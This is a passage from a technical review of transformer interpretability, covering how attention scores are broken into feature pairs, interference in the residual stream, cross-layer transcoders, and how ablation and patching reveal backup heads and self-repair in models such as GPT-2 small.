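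The researchers tested the opposite idea on 185 generated sentences that listed five cities as all being in the same country, although one was not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

They then looked for this relation in the head's queries and keys. They took the query for each country and the key for each city from short neutral phrases, and subtracted the average query and the average key to remove what all countries or cities have in common. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities averaged −0.47, compared with +0.01 for foreign cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head's query and key weights reverse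 the sign of the relation.

The head therefore seems to suppress the cities that belong to the country rather than detect the one that doesn't. If all five cities start with a score of 0 and the country's query subtracts 2 from the scores of its own four cities, the foreign city gets an attention weight of 0.65 and the others get 0.09 each, even though the foreign city's score hasn't changed.

The head was less consistent on ordinary text. Some of its top examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out. In the most puzzling example, the "Ivory" of "Ivory Coast" attended to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87.

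In a passage about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues broke the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. The largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Replacing it with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, lowered the weight to 0.10.

The word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia, so something must have written the Zambia feature at its position. The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. The researchers searched for a head that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found one in an earlier layer. The earlier head's OV circuit writes the same Zambia features that the later head's keys read, which makes this a case of K-composition. Removing the earlier head's output at "a" would test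 this link more directly.

Same-set suppression explains only part of the example. When Luger and colleagues tried 51 other African countries in place of Ivory Coast, the median weight was 0.27, well above the weight for Zambia, as expected, but far below 0.87. Something else must make "Ivory" attend so strongly, and they say they only partly understand this head.

### Writing the score as pairs of features

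Luger and colleagues broke down the score with a method called QK attribution, which Kamath and colleagues had developed in the same 2025 work that described concordance heads. A sparse autoencoder first rewrites the stream at each token as a sum of feature directions d with strengths f. Substituting these sums into the score gives

score_ij ≈ Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) f_b(j) (d_aᵀ W_QK d_b)

Each term depends on how strongly one feature is present at the attending token, how strongly another is present at the attended token, and how the head's weights relate the two. If 50 features are active at each token, there are 2,500 terms, which a researcher can sort by size.

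The formula becomes exact if one adds terms for the autoencoder's errors and its bias, a vector that is constant across tokens. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the bias terms. These can matter a lot, because when a feature at the attended token pairs with the constant part of the query, it attracts attention from every later token.

An attribution graph shows how a model reaches one particular prediction. Its nodes are features, and its edges show how strongly one feature influences another. Earlier graphs treated attention patterns as given. For "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", such a graph showed that Claude Haiku 3.5 predicted "Sally" by copying it from the first sentence, but not why the model attended to that word. Kamath and colleagues used QK attribution to add this missing explanation.

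The new graphs also had to show which heads each edge depends on. This is hard when two features are many layers apart, because so many chains of heads could link them. Kamath and colleagues avoided the problem by describing the stream with features after every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The contribution of head h to an edge from feature s to feature t is then

f_s × f_t × (d_tᵀ W_OV^h d_s) × (attention weight of head h)

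However, steps through MLP layers are no longer linear in these graphs, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt being studied.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copied "Sally" appeared to combine two rules, one for attending to names in general and one for attending to the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in these heads' keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts instead. An earlier set of heads had carried information about "Aunt" to "Sally". These earlier heads acted as previous-token heads in this example, but the largest terms in their attention scores paired first names with titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.".

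One attention score can have several independent causes, as it did with a longer name, "Aunt Mary Sue". A "Mary" feature at the second "Mary" paired with a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue", and aunt-or-uncle features at the two tokens paired with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", were weak. A single query direction and a single key direction couldn't produce this result, because they would also give large cross terms.

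On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the important heads attended to tokens with "correct answer" features. Part of this attention came from the query's bias, so these heads always tend to attend to correct answers. Features that indicated a multiple-choice question strengthened the tendency. The researchers tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on the right option and adding them to a wrong one. They couldn't fully trace how the model had identified the right answer, because much of the information from other tokens was in the part of the residual stream that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

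The method also clarified what concordance and discordance heads compare. In a question about whether a banana is yellow, pairing the "yellow" and "banana" features raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while pairing "red" with "banana" did the reverse. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in these heads' queries changed the model's answer from yes to no. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model works out the banana's colour first and then compares it with the colour in the question, although they had expected it to.

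These interventions are good evidence that the feature pairs affect the model's answers. The interventions don't give a general account of any head, because the researchers labelled heads by their role on a single prompt. In the "Aunt Sally" test, they also had to change the scores of roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applies a similar breakdown to a model trained further to make its attention sparse, which leaves fewer heads to explain.

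Feature pairs can also miss the effect of position. Many models represent position by rotating queries and keys, a method called rotary position embedding. The rotation affects the score but isn't in the stream, so features of the stream can't represent it. If a text mentioned several aunts, for example, "Sally" should receive information from the nearest "Aunt", and the feature pairs wouldn't explain how the head finds it. Bushnaq and colleagues use weight pieces that explicitly include the rotation, but so far they have studied pairs of pieces within a layer, not how pieces in different attention layers interact.

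### Choosing a smaller set of pairs

Luger and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features, which allows 100 trillion possible pairs. Only a few pairs are active on any one prompt, but a general description of a head would have to summarize all of them. Other methods therefore choose directions to suit the head, so that each query direction pairs with only one key direction.

Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn such pairs, in a method they call QK diagonalisation. One network turns a head's queries into features and another does the same for its keys. The first query feature interacts only with the first key feature, the second with the second, and so on:

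score_ij ≈ q₁(i) k₁(j) + q₂(i) k₂(j) + q₃(i) k₃(j) + …

A softmax turns the sums into an attention pattern, and training makes this pattern resemble the original while keeping few features active. A small group of induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and the rebuilt patterns were still inaccurate. When the researchers trained on all heads in a layer jointly, many of the remaining features cancelled out, with half raising scores and half lowering them. This fits their suspicion that pairs of single directions are too simple.

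Singular value decomposition gives pairs of directions without any training. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, applied it to the QK matrices of GPT-2 small. Each matrix has 64 query directions u and 64 key directions v, so each score is a sum of 64 terms:

score_ij = Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j)

Franco and Crovella separate signal from noise by discarding the largest set of terms that add up to zero or less. If the terms are 6, 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2, the last four add up to zero and are discarded, leaving 6 and 3. In GPT-2 small, 20 or fewer of the 64 terms usually remained, and often only two or three.

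The number of terms varied with the head's function. Head 4.11, a previous-token head, mainly used one, which makes sense if it only has to recognize neighbouring positions. Head 8.6, an inhibition head, consistently used about six. Head 3.0 used many. That would suit a duplicate-token head, which has to compare words in many directions, although Balogh's control experiment casts doubt on that role.

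To find the cause of a score, Franco and Crovella measured how much each earlier head had written along the important directions. Several heads already known to matter stood out, which they hadn't when all 64 directions were used, because then many earlier heads seemed to influence the name mover heads.

They traced the name task from the previous section on 256 prompts. The most frequent connections involved 21 heads. The trace found 11 of the 16 known heads it could have reached. Subtracting the signal on a connection usually made the model worse at the task, and strengthening it usually made the model better, even though these changes barely altered the stream vector.

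*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) provides some evidence that singular vectors correspond to features the model uses, although they need not. In Pythia models, attention came to depend on a few singular vectors only after training. When the researchers randomly rotated the vectors but kept the singular values the same, the effect disappeared. The vectors that contributed most often had some of the smallest singular values, so a few dominant directions in the weights can't explain the result. A head may still need to recognize more than 64 features, which is too many for each to have its own singular vector.

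Franco and Crovella's original method leaves out MLP layers and covers only heads that put more than half their attention on one token. It also omits negative terms, which often determine when a head does not attend. In the place-name head, the evidence suggests that negative terms are the main mechanism.

### Competition between keys

A complete explanation of a token's score doesn't explain its attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Suppose one token has a score of 3 and ten others have 0. The first gets a weight of 0.67. If we add a token with a score of 5, the first token's weight falls to 0.11, although its score and the features behind it haven't changed. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the feature pairs for every token, including those that lower a score, but they have no automatic way to find the pairs that matter for how attention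 is divided among the tokens.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues found that such competition was common in GPT-2 small (*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, 2025). They tried to describe the outputs of individual heads with simple rules about pairs of features. One output feature seemed to detect web addresses, since it became active when "com" attended to an earlier "://". But if "twitter" also appeared in the text, it drew attention away from "://" and weakened the feature. A researcher who examined only the pair "://" and "com" would miss this exception.

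They tested such distractors in the first layer by adding a distracting word to the start of real examples. The output feature became weaker on average, and weaker still as they added more copies of the word. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the examples that matched a simple rule also contained a distractor.

Competition between tokens for attention can also let a head count how often a word occurs. Suppose the start token has a score of 2 and each occurrence of "games" has a score of 0. Ignoring all other tokens, one occurrence gets a weight of 0.12, while three together get 0.29. The head writes more when the word is more frequent, even though each occurrence has the same score. Friedman and colleagues found a feature in the first layer that tended to become stronger as "games" was repeated.

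*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to the singular-value method that accounts for competition between tokens. Each possible signal is what one earlier part of the model writes along one singular direction. The method ranks the signals by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax, then removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. A signal that adds 5 to every token's score doesn't count, because the softmax weights stay the same. The method also handles rotary position embeddings and includes MLP layers.

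This made the circuits much smaller. For the name task in Gemma-2 2B, an open model from Google, the average number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215. Because the method stops as soon as the weight is low enough, it can omit signals that also contributed. The smaller circuit therefore shows causes that the head's attention depended on, but may not include all of them.

The circuits also showed that the same heads can attend for different reasons. In GPT-2 small, the signals that helped identify the right name changed with the order of the names. When Franco and colleagues gave models the task in four languages, the circuits reused many of the same heads, but the signals between them often differed by language.

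Knowing which signal caused the attention doesn't always reveal what the signal means. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from text that strongly activated it, then tested whether the description fitted such text better than random text. The description fitted better for 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B.

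## Many layers writing to one residual stream

All the signals that link heads in different layers travel through the residual stream, which has the same width at every depth. Adding layers therefore increases the number of components that read from and write to the stream, but not its width. When the outputs of two layers overlap, a later layer that reads one of them also picks up part of the other.

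### How depth crowds the stream

In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer writes to a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, so one attention layer could fill the whole 768-dimensional stream if its heads didn't overlap. The model has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each. Together, their heads and neurons have 46,080 output directions, or 60 for each dimension of the stream.

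In 2021, Elhage and colleagues gave the more extreme example of a 50-layer model. Each MLP layer typically has four neurons per dimension of the residual stream, so after 25 layers, 100 times as many neurons as dimensions have written to the stream. The same number of neurons will read from it in the second half of the model. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected the stream to be unusually hard to interpret, and preferred to study the connections between pairs of layers.

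These ratios include everything that could write to the stream, but much of it is inactive on any one token. In the test described earlier, the largest Gemma 3 model needed only about a fifth of its neurons per token. At that rate, the 50-layer model would still have about 20 active neurons per dimension by the halfway point. But related neurons may write much the same information, so the number of separate signals could be far smaller.

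### Heads and neurons that erase

A layer can free space by adding the negative of something an earlier layer wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in the weights. Some neurons read along one direction and write in nearly the opposite one, so they subtract what they detect. Some heads attend mostly to the current token and have OV matrices with large negative eigenvalues, which has a similar effect. These neurons and heads might be removing old information to free space, or they might remove it only in certain contexts, as part of some other computation.

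Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer language model. They followed the output of one head in the first layer, L0H2, through the rest of the model. If b is the head's output and a is the stream vector at some later point, the share of the output that remains is

(a · b) / ‖b‖²

This share stayed close to 1 through the first two layers, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads wrote to the stream. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they removed about 91 per cent of its output. When the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from the six heads' value inputs, the share stayed at 0.91. Most of the erasure therefore depends on V-composition between L0H2 and the later heads.

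Erasure can mislead someone who studies the first head alone. A common shortcut, direct logit attribution, multiplies a head's output by the unembedding matrix to see which words it makes more likely, assuming that no later layer changes that output. By this measure, L0H2 helped the model choose "bottom" over "top" after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". But the head seemed to promote "bottom" just as much when it received unrelated text, so it wasn't using the prompt. The study covers one head in one small model, and we don't know how common such complete erasure is.

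Old information can also fade without any head erasing it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites a finding by Heimersheim and Turner that the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth in several models. Because layer normalization rescales the stream, a head's output then makes up a smaller and smaller share of the input to later layers.

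### A rough estimate of interference

We can estimate how much overlapping features disturb one another by treating each feature's direction as a random unit vector in 768 dimensions. The squares of a unit vector's coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/768. The squared dot product of two random unit vectors has the same average, so the dot product's typical size is 1/√768, or about 0.036, and it is as often positive as negative.

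Now let a later layer read a feature that is present at strength 1 while 50 other features are also present at strength 1. Each of the others changes the reading by about 0.036, up or down. Because these errors partly cancel, their combined size grows with the square root of their number:

√50 × 0.036 ≈ 0.26

The layer reads 1, give or take 0.26, and the same noise affects its readings of absent features. If it counts any reading above 0.5 as a detection, it will wrongly detect an absent feature about 2.5 per cent of the time. In a model with 100,000 features, that would be about 2,500 false detections at every token. With only five active features, the noise falls to 0.08 and false detections practically disappear. Making the stream 16 times as wide also reduces the noise, to about 0.06 with 50 active features.

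Fifty active features per token is a plausible order of magnitude. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used learned features to describe the MLP layers of an 18-layer model and found that an average of 88 were active per token. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the average was 235.

The estimate assumes that feature directions are random and that active features are equally strong and occur independently. Trained features need not meet these assumptions. Training can place features that often occur together at right angles and let those that never do overlap more. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small network on two sets of 100 features, with only one set in use at a time. Overlaps varied more between the sets than within them, and some between-set overlaps were large and negative. Large overlaps between the sets do little harm because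 the features involved never occur together. In another toy network, with very sparse features, no overlap exceeded a certain size, whereas random directions would occasionally produce larger ones.

The noise in a real model could also be higher than the estimate. If related features such as "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" have similar directions and often occur together, they will interfere more than random features. The estimate covers only the interference from storing features. Gurnee and colleagues point out that when neurons compute with overlapping features, their activation functions add much more interference, in ways researchers don't fully understand.

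### Virtual weights

The stream is linear, so we can calculate how strongly any earlier part connects to any later one. Suppose a neuron in layer 2 writes along the vector w and a neuron in layer 9 reads along the vector g. If we ignore layer normalization, each unit of the first neuron's activation directly adds g · w to the second neuron's input, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call this number a virtual weight. For two whole layers, the matrix of virtual weights is the product of the later layer's input weights and the earlier layer's output weights, W_I² W_O¹. The same calculation works for learned features, which also have read and write directions.

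In principle, virtual weights let researchers map a model's circuits without running it on any text, but many of these weights are by-products of superposition. Between two MLP layers of GPT-2 small, the table of virtual weights has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million. Every connection passes through the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so training can't set all these entries independently, and strengthening one useful connection also changes others.

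The triangle from the first section, with three features in two dimensions, is a small example. Ideally, each feature would connect to itself with a weight of 1 and to the others with a weight of 0. The actual virtual weights are the dot products of the features' directions, which are 1 for a feature with itself and −0.5 for any two different features. Olah and colleagues call unwanted connections like these "interference weights". Someone who took these weights literally would conclude that each feature inhibits the other two, but this inhibition serves no purpose.

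Interference can also be helpful, as Anthropic noted in its May 2023 update. The interference between two connections is the overlap of their source features multiplied by the overlap of their target features. Suppose a model has a connection of strength 1 from "Paris" to "say France". If "London" overlaps with "Paris" by 0.2, and "say England" overlaps with "say France" by 0.3, there is an apparent connection of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 from "London" to "say England", which happens to push the model towards the right answer.

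### Telling real connections from by-products

Olah and colleagues defined interference weights in two ways. One compares the actual weights with the ideal weights a model would have if it didn't need superposition. The other removes one connection at a time and counts it as interference if the loss doesn't rise.

They then trained two toy networks, from different random starting points, to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions. The real connections, from each feature to itself, were clearly positive in both. The interference weights were unrelated across the two networks, so a strong one in the first didn't predict the corresponding weight in the second. After longer training, the real weights matched perfectly but the interference weights still didn't. Anthropic had seen a similar pattern when it compared two one-layer language models, which suggests that interference weights also occur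 outside toy models.

In these networks, a researcher could find the real connections by ignoring the small weights. This didn't work for a harder toy task, in which the network had to combine features instead of copying them. The task had 128 features in 16 dimensions, and only about 200 of the 16,384 possible connections were part of it. The real weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. The researchers got this result only in networks they hadn't fully trained, and they describe the whole study as very preliminary.

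Testing every connection by removing it would be far too expensive in a large model with millions of features. A cheaper approach is to check which features are active together on real text. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature in their 18-layer model that makes it name a game. Many of the feature's strongest virtual weights led to apparently unrelated features. The researchers then adjusted the virtual weight V from feature i to feature j as follows:

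adjusted weight = V × (average of a_i a_j) / (average of a_j)

Here a_i and a_j are the features' strengths on each token. If the two are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. After this adjustment, many more of the strongest connections made sense, but some tiny virtual weights also moved to the top because their features were so often active together.

The adjustment also hides inhibition. In Claude Haiku 3.5, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. If the suppression were always complete, the two would never be active together, and the adjusted weight would be zero even though the connection was important.

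Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points to another problem with reading weights directly. A neuron may contribute to different features depending on the context, so even a real connection between two neurons may not have a single meaning.

Interference weights may still matter. They connect features in the trained model, and some researchers suspect that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think these weights probably matter less for alignment than real weights do, but aren't fully convinced.

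### Features spread over layers

Superposition might also extend across layers. Each layer reads everything that the layer before it read, plus that layer's output. If a computation doesn't need the earlier layer's output, the two layers can work on it almost in parallel, much like two heads in the same layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) call this cross-layer superposition in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, and suggest that it would be natural in a model with more layers than its computation has steps.

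The neuron that responds to "it's", "and/" and "many of" may be a simple case of cross-layer superposition. Only the residual stream distinguished its different meanings. In January 2024, Anthropic described this as a possible instance of cross-layer superposition, and listed building a toy language model that shows the phenomenon as an open problem.

Jermyn and colleagues looked for features shared between attention layers in an 18-layer model. They trained three sparse autoencoders on layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads. The first reconstructed the value vectors of all heads in layer 4, the second did the same for layer 10, and the third reconstructed both layers jointly. For the same reconstruction error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the other two combined. They took this as significant evidence that attention layers share representations.

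However, the number of features would also halve if the same information stayed in the stream. Suppose 30 features are present at layer 4 and all of them are still there at layer 10. If heads in both layers read them, the separate autoencoders need 30 features each, or 60 in total, while the joint one needs only 30. This is true even if no head shares a computation with a head in the other layer. The experiment shows that the two layers read much of the same information, but not whether they process it together.

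Lindsey and colleagues' results suggest that simple persistence is not the whole explanation. They trained a crosscoder, a type of sparse autoencoder that covers all layers at once and gives each feature a separate direction in each layer. Most features were strongest in one layer and weaker before and after it, often fading gradually. If the features had only stayed in the stream, their directions would have remained the same, but many drifted substantially even where the features were still strong. Later layers therefore seem to rewrite features along new directions. This doesn't establish that several layers compute a feature jointly, because one layer might create it and the next only amplify it.

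Crosscoders can make a feature look more widely distributed across layers than it is. According to *fmxcoders*, a more recent paper, a typical feature in a standard crosscoder has directions in many layers, but only one or two layers determine when it is active.

### Shorter chains with cross-layer transcoders

If a feature persists through ten layers, separate dictionaries for each layer may contain ten copies of it in total. A graph of the model's computation then contains a long chain in which the feature appears to cause itself. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example with three features, one computed from the other two. Separate dictionaries produce 13 features in this case, while a crosscoder needs only three.

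Ameisen and colleagues shortened such chains with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that MLP layer and every later one. The predicted output of MLP layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

where a_k lists the strengths of the features that read at layer k, and D_k→ℓ contains the directions they write at layer ℓ. In the 18-layer model, the average path from the input to the output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder.

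For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders found a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read and avoids losing the path when one feature in a long chain is missing.

But the chain may have been part of how the model worked. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. If it happens in the original model, the shorter explanation describes a different mechanism that gives the same output.

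Training may favour such shortcuts. Suppose a feature in layer 1 activates a feature in layer 2, and each writes its own output. A cross-layer transcoder can produce both outputs with the first feature alone, which lowers its sparsity penalty because one feature is active instead of two. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model of logical operations whose true circuit was known. The transcoder replaced multi-step computations with sums of single steps. The evidence that this also happens in language models is preliminary.

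Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features and comparing the effects with those in the original model. One layer later, the two sets of effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs therefore show short-range effects more reliably than they show exactly how a change spreads through the whole model.

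### Connections that combine many heads

Cross-layer transcoders replace the MLP layers but leave the attention heads in place. If one feature influences another at a later token, at least one head must have carried the information. The graph shows this influence as a single connection, whose strength is the sum over every possible path through the heads. With three attention layers of 12 heads in between, there are already 2,196 possible sequences of heads.

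Very different mechanisms can add up to the same connection strength. Suppose one head adds 3 to the later feature's input, and a virtual head made of two other heads subtracts 2. The graph shows a connection of strength 1, just as it would if a single head had added 1. A researcher couldn't tell from the graph that removing the first head would reverse the connection, leaving a strength of −2. The graph also doesn't show how many steps the information took or what route it followed.

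Jermyn and colleagues added features of the attention layers' outputs to these graphs. The new features showed the layer and token at which information moved, but they were less useful than the researchers had expected because they were often easy to guess from the original graph. They also aren't tied to specific heads. The method Kamath and colleagues later developed divides each connection among heads, but it needs features after every layer, so a feature that persists through ten layers again takes ten steps.

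### Narrow channels between heads

Signals in a crowded stream can still be easy to read, because two heads can communicate through a few directions that other components mostly don't use. Merullo and colleagues found such channels in GPT-2 small. One of them, described earlier, connects duplicate-token head 3.0 to inhibition head 7.9 and uses two dimensions.

They also split the inhibition heads into one-direction components to study the signals that steer name mover head 9.9 away from a name. These signals enter through the name mover's queries. In head 8.6, one component matched the name mover's input better than the rest by five standard deviations. The other inhibition heads also had one or two components that stood out.

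Merullo and colleagues measured the effect as the name mover's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. This difference was normally about 0.7. It was still 0.3 when they kept only the best-matching component of each inhibition head, but fell to 0.04 when they kept only each head's strongest component. A component can therefore be important for communication even if it accounts for little of what its head writes.

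The signal encodes a name's position in the sentence rather than the name itself. The researchers replaced the output of head 8.10 with a vector along a single direction and varied its length and sign. At one end of the range, the name mover's attention shifted away from the first name, and at the other end it shifted away from the second, regardless of what the names were.

A channel this narrow has limited capacity. Merullo and colleagues tested this by giving the model a shopping list, then the same list reordered with one item missing, and asking it to name the missing item. With more than two items, one direction was no longer enough to make the name mover attend to each of them. Three directions from the inhibition heads worked better. Different regions of this three-dimensional space corresponded to different positions in the list, but with about nine or ten items the regions became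 small and fragmented.

Setting the signal to a suitable region for the correct answer raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64 to 86 per cent. On eight-item lists, accuracy rose to about 51 per cent, roughly what the unmodified model achieved with four items. The model's trouble with longer lists therefore comes partly from how it uses this channel, although the smaller gains on long lists suggest that the channel's capacity is also limited.

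It's unclear how many connections between heads are this easy to read. Merullo and colleagues found that no component stood out in the K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head, perhaps because matching many different words takes many dimensions. Their method also doesn't directly apply to query and key connections in models with rotary position embeddings, and it worked best when they already knew which heads to examine.

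They used the weights to look for new connections to the name mover, and the strongest came from head 8.3. This head attended to "pork" from "eating" but not from "drinking", so it may help the name mover find a word that fits the context. But changing its signal on ordinary text had inconsistent effects on where the name mover attended. The researchers had found a likely channel between the two heads but couldn't say exactly what information it carried.

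## What removing or patching one head can show

A head's weights show what it could pass on, and its attention pattern shows which tokens it attended to. To find out whether a prediction depends on the head, researchers change its output and run the rest of the model again. The result depends on the replacement they choose and on how the change affects the later layers.

### Three kinds of experiment

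Ablation tests whether the model needs the head. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, mean ablation with its average over many texts, and resample ablation with its output on some other text. These methods can have very different effects. Suppose one number in a head's output is 6 when a statement is true and 2 when it is false. Mean ablation sets it to 4, which doesn't indicate whether the statement is true. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which may affect later layers as an even stronger sign of a false statement than the usual 2.

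Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale:

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

Here a is the original value, a′ is its value on the matching prompt with the opposite answer, m is the midpoint of the two, and v is the replacement. The original value gives λ = 1, the midpoint gives 0 and the opposite value gives −1. In the example, zero ablation gives −2 for a true statement and +2 for a false one. A researcher using it to delete the signal would instead double it in both cases, and also reverse it for the true statement.

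Activation patching tests whether a particular difference between two prompts affects the model's answer through the head. Researchers run the model on an original prompt and an altered one that differs in one respect, such as which name occurs twice, then copy the head's output from one run into the other. Copying from the altered run into the original ("noising") tests whether the head's information is necessary for the answer. Copying from the original run into the altered one ("denoising") tests whether it is enough to restore the answer. Anything the two prompts have in common stays the same, so patching can't detect a head that contributes equally to both.

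Path patching tests which route a head's effect takes. It changes the head's output as received by one later component and leaves it unchanged for the others. If an inhibition head affects the answer only through a name mover head, patching that one route should change the answer about as much as patching the inhibition head's whole output.

### Two heads with the same answer

Suppose heads A and B each write 1 to the same coordinate when the next word should be "Jerry". A later MLP layer adds 4 to the logit of "Jerry" if the coordinate is at least 1, and nothing if it is 0. The vocabulary has ten words, and the other nine have logits of 0.

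| Removed | Coordinate | Logit of "Jerry" | Probability of "Jerry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | 4 | 86% |
| A | 1 | 4 | 86% |
| B | 1 | 4 | 86% |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 10% |

Removing one head at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Denoising would show that both do. On a prompt where neither head writes anything, copying in the original output of either A or B alone raises the probability from 10 to 86 per cent.

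If the MLP layer instead required a coordinate of 2, removing either head would destroy the answer, but restoring just one in the altered run would not recover it. Testing both removal and restoration therefore helps to distinguish heads that can replace each other from heads that work only together.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a 2019 study that removed each of the 144 heads of BERT, an older language model, and found that most contributed little. The paper also points out that such a test assumes heads are independent, which often isn't true. A small effect shows that the model doesn't need that head much as long as the others remain.

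### A head that only looks important

The opposite mistake is also possible, especially with polysemantic heads. Suppose a head copies digits in web links, but inside quotations it lowers the score of the closing quotation mark until the quotation is complete. A researcher tests digit copying on the prompt *He wrote: "Room 47 is free, so meet me in Room 4*, which should continue with "7", but other heads do the copying on this prompt.

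| Next token | Logit with the head | Logit without it |
|---|---|---|
| **7** | 5 | 5 |
| **any other digit** | 2 | 2 |
| **closing quotation mark** | 1 | 6 |

Without the head, the model predicts a quotation mark and fails the test, but "7" still leads the other digits by 3, as before. A researcher who looked only at the failed test would probably take it as confirmation that the head copies the digit here, since it is already known to copy digits elsewhere. Patching would also reveal the mistake. If the researcher replaced the head's output with its output from the same sentence with "Room 48" in place of "Room 47", nothing would change, because the head isn't carrying the digit.

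### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Real models have heads that behave somewhat like A and B. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which first mapped the circuit behind the "Jerry and Mary" task in GPT-2 small, identified "backup name mover heads". These heads don't normally move the correct name to the output, but they do when researchers remove the regular name mover heads.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the effect of removing heads by the change in the margin between the logits of the correct name and the repeated one. Removing the three main name movers reduced the margin by only about 11 per cent, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backup heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the increase was helping to produce the correct answer. Removing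 the name movers and the backups together reduced the margin by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

To find backups without knowing them in advance, Gong and colleagues removed each remaining head twice, once from the intact model and once after taking out the name movers, and ranked the heads by how much the effect of removing them grew. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best measure based on the intact model alone. But when the researchers first took out other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking was no better than chance at identifying the backups.

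In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one whole attention layer of a language model, another made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of a network during training.

### Compensation without a replacement

A prediction can also change little after an ablation even when no other part of the model replaces the removed head's contribution. Suppose a head adds 10 to a logit and a later layer responds by subtracting 7. If we remove the head, the later layer stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 3. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) calls this "anti-erasure" and found it in small sets of MLP neurons. The copy suppression head 10.7, described earlier, can produce the same effect because it lowers a word's score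 only when earlier layers are predicting that word.

Layer normalisation can also offset part of the effect of removing a head. Suppose removing the head shortens the stream vector from length 10 to 8. The normalisation step before the unembedding then divides by 8 instead of 10, so everything else in the stream counts 25 per cent more. If the other parts already favour the right answer, this increase makes up for some of the loss.

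Estimates differ on how much normalisation contributes to self-repair. The 2024 study attributed part of the self-repair it measured to normalisation. Gong and colleagues repeated their ablations with the normalisation factors fixed at their original values, and the effects of the backup heads still grew about 80 per cent as much as when the factors could change. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked in newer models. They mostly swapped a signal for its opposite instead of deleting it. Such a swap needn't shorten the stream vector, so their figure may be too low for ordinary ablation.

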